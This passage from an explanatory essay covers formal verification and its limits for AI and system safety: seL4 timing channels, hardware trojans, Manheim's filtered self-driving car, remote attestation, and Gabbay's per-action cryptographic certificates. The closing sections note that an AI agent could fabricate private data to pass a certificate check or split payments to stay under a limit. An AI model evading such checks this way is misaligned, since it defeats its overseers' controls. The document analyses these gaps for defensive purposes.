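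This is impressive evidence, but not a proof for the whole aircraft. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that the connection between the component proofs and the overall security analysis "remains informal". The hackers' failure helps fill that gap, because they could have exposed an assumption the researchers had overlooked. ARIA's cybersecurity projects now schedule attacks like these every eight weeks. But HACMS excluded attacks on the hardware, and radio jamming could still cut the drone off from its operator. The security proofs also didn't cover whether the autopilot chose a sensible route.

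### Attacks on the hardware

An attacker can get around a correct proof about software by using the Rowhammer attack on computer memory or by exploiting how long operations take.

Suppose a malicious program can read a secret key but has no permission to send it anywhere. A second program, the spy, has an internet connection. The two share no readable memory, but they use the same *cache*, a small, fast store of recently used data. To send a 1, the first program fills the cache with its own data, which slows the spy on its next turn. To send a 0, it leaves the cache alone. If the spy gets 1,000 turns a second, it can receive a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second. seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover this channel because its model of the hardware leaves out timing.

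The kernel can close the channel by clearing every trace of the first program and always waiting the same length of time before it starts the second. Sison reports that most modern chips lack some of the features this requires. His group worked with ETH Zürich on an experimental chip design that has them, and is now extending the seL4 proofs to cover timing. If this succeeds, a few specific requirements for the chip will replace the broad assumption that nothing leaks through timing.

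An attacker could also sabotage a chip before anyone buys it. Tegmark and Omohundro cite researchers who designed a chip with a hidden component that stores a little charge whenever a program uses a certain rare instruction. After enough repetitions, the component opens a back door that checking the software alone would not reveal.

Tegmark and Omohundro would protect chips after they leave the factory by adding sensors for temperature, pressure, radiation and other signs of tampering. If the sensors detected an attack, the chip would erase its secret keys. This would prevent theft, but it would also give vandals an easy way to disable the device. The researchers want proofs that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, which they list as an open problem.

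### From verified software to a safe car

The researcher David Manheim uses the example of self-driving cars to argue that guarantees can extend from software to the physical world. He combines four parts backed by different kinds of evidence.

| Part of the car | What it has to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Run the software without crashing or letting programs interfere with one another | Proof, if the hardware works |
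| Sensors | Miss other cars and people no more often than a stated rate | Measurement |
| Driving rules | Keep the car from causing a crash | Proof, given assumptions about brakes, roads and other people |
| Filter on the driving AI | Block any command that breaks the rules | Proof about the filter's code, once someone has written it |

The driving rules come from RSS and include the safe-distance formula. The AI can remain an unverified neural network because the filter checks its commands.

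Adding up the chances that each assumption fails gives an upper limit on the chance that the whole system fails. Suppose that in an hour of driving, the sensors miss something important with probability one in a million, the brakes or road surface are worse than assumed with probability one in ten million, and the computer hardware fails with probability one in a billion. If the software proofs are correct, the chance that the car causes a crash in that hour is at most 1.101 in a million. This limit holds even if the failures are related.

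The sensors account for more than 90% of the total. Better proofs about the software would not reduce the total, and a perfect computer would reduce it by only about a thousandth. The sensor figure also has to come from testing, which under the 3/n rule requires three million hours without a serious miss.

Manheim first wrote that such cars would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. A critic replied that a car could also misjudge a slippery road or misread the road layout, and that pedestrians don't always behave as RSS assumes. Manheim then changed "have" to "cause" and added conditions, including that no pedestrian suddenly jumps into the road. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, suggested calling the approach "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far engineers can reduce those assumptions. Manheim adopted the phrase for his title.

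Changing "have" to "cause" makes the claim match what RSS guarantees. This is a fair standard for assigning blame, but passengers care about every crash. Suppose the car causes at most one crash in a million hours, but brakes so unexpectedly that other drivers hit it once every 10,000 hours. It would meet the guarantee and still be in about 100 crashes every million hours.

Critics also doubt that the filter can work. One argued that it would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim replied that most of the rules limit speed and distance, which a simple program can check. He is probably right about the program, but it depends on neural networks to locate other cars and people. Dietterich objects that these networks must detect when an object is unfamiliar, such as a new kind of scooter, and he believes nobody can guarantee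 that they will. Manheim agrees that safety in an open world can't be proved in general and defends only the narrower claim about causing crashes.

Omohundro also raised the problem that criminals could use self-driving cars to block roads or deliver explosives, even if the cars obeyed every traffic rule. Manheim would leave most such crimes to other safeguards, since he doesn't want cars that detect possible thieves and won't start for them.

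In HACMS, the guarantees for the parts combined into a guarantee for the whole system much better than they would for a car. The researchers wanted to prevent unauthorised commands from reaching the flight computer, and the kernel controlled every route to it from the camera software. A car's safety also depends on the weather and other drivers, which none of its components control.

### Showing which system is running

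A regulator who has checked a proof about a car's software still needs to know that the car is running that software. The usual solution starts with a *hash*, a short value computed from the program that changes if anyone alters even one character. The developer signs the hash with a secret key to show where the program came from. If the developer also publishes the source code and build instructions, the regulator can compile the program independently and compare the hashes.

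The car then has to show that it has loaded this program, which is called *remote attestation*:

1. The regulator sends the car a new random number.
2. A protected part of the car's computer calculates the hash of the loaded program.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a key stored in the hardware.
4. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the proof.

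The random number prevents the car from reusing an old answer. But anyone who extracts the key can make another computer impersonate the car, so the regulator has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. *HYDRA* (2017), an attestation system built on seL4, also depends on the kernel's assumptions that the hardware hasn't been tampered with and that the start-up code is correct.

Security experts seem to consider secure hardware at least as important as formal verification. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, protecting running AI systems inside secure hardware ranked fourth in importance, tamper-resistant modules for storing AI models ranked eighth, and formal verification ranked ninth.

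Attestation is also limited because the same program can behave differently with different data. For an AI system, the hash would have to cover the model's parameters as well as the program. If the AI can download new instructions, the regulator would need a rule about those too.

### Certificates for single actions

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching a short cryptographic proof to each action an AI takes, showing that the action follows an agreed rule. The recipient would check the proof and reject the action if the check fails, without needing to know which program chose the action.

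To make such proofs possible, Gabbay translates logic into arithmetic. A true statement gets the value 0 and a false one gets a positive number:

- "a equals b" becomes (a − b)², which is 0 only if the two are equal.
- "Both statements are true" becomes the sum of their values, which is 0 only if both are 0.
- "At least one is true" becomes the product, which is 0 if either is 0.

Suppose an AI agent may pay an invoice only if the payment p equals the invoiced amount q and the supplier's number s is 4 or 7. The rule becomes

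(p − q)² + (s − 4)²(s − 7)² = 0.

If the agent pays £500 on a £500 invoice from supplier 7, the result is 0 and the payment follows the rule. If the supplier's number is 5, the result is 1 × 4 = 4, so the agent can't produce a valid certificate. The same method can cover longer calculations if the agent supplies each intermediate step.

The certificate identifies the rule, the action, the public information and the settings for the check, and contains the proof. With a *zero-knowledge* proof, the agent can show that its private data satisfy the rule without revealing them. A company could prove that it paid the invoiced amount to an approved supplier without disclosing the amount or the supplier. The recipient can check the proof without repeating the calculation. If the cryptography is sound, a false claim has only a tiny chance of passing the check.

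However, such a proof shows only that some data satisfying the rule exist. If nothing ties the private data to a real invoice, the agent can invent them. The rule could require the supplier's signature on the invoice, but the recipient would then have to trust the supplier's key. Similarly, in a power grid, a certificate that every line is below its temperature limit is little evidence of safety if the agent made up the meter readings.

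Gabbay presents the mathematics and an outline, with no measurements from a working system. Work to turn the method into practical cryptography is still in progress, and the resources needed to produce the proofs are an open question. The program that translates rules into arithmetic could also contain errors, so engineers would have to test or verify it.

Gabbay also says that a certificate can't show that the rule is right, and that this gap "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone". For example, a company might let its agent make any payment below £10,000 without approval. The agent could then send £54,000 to a fraudster in six payments of £9,000, each with a valid certificate. A daily limit would stop this, but someone reading the rule would have to notice that it lacks one.
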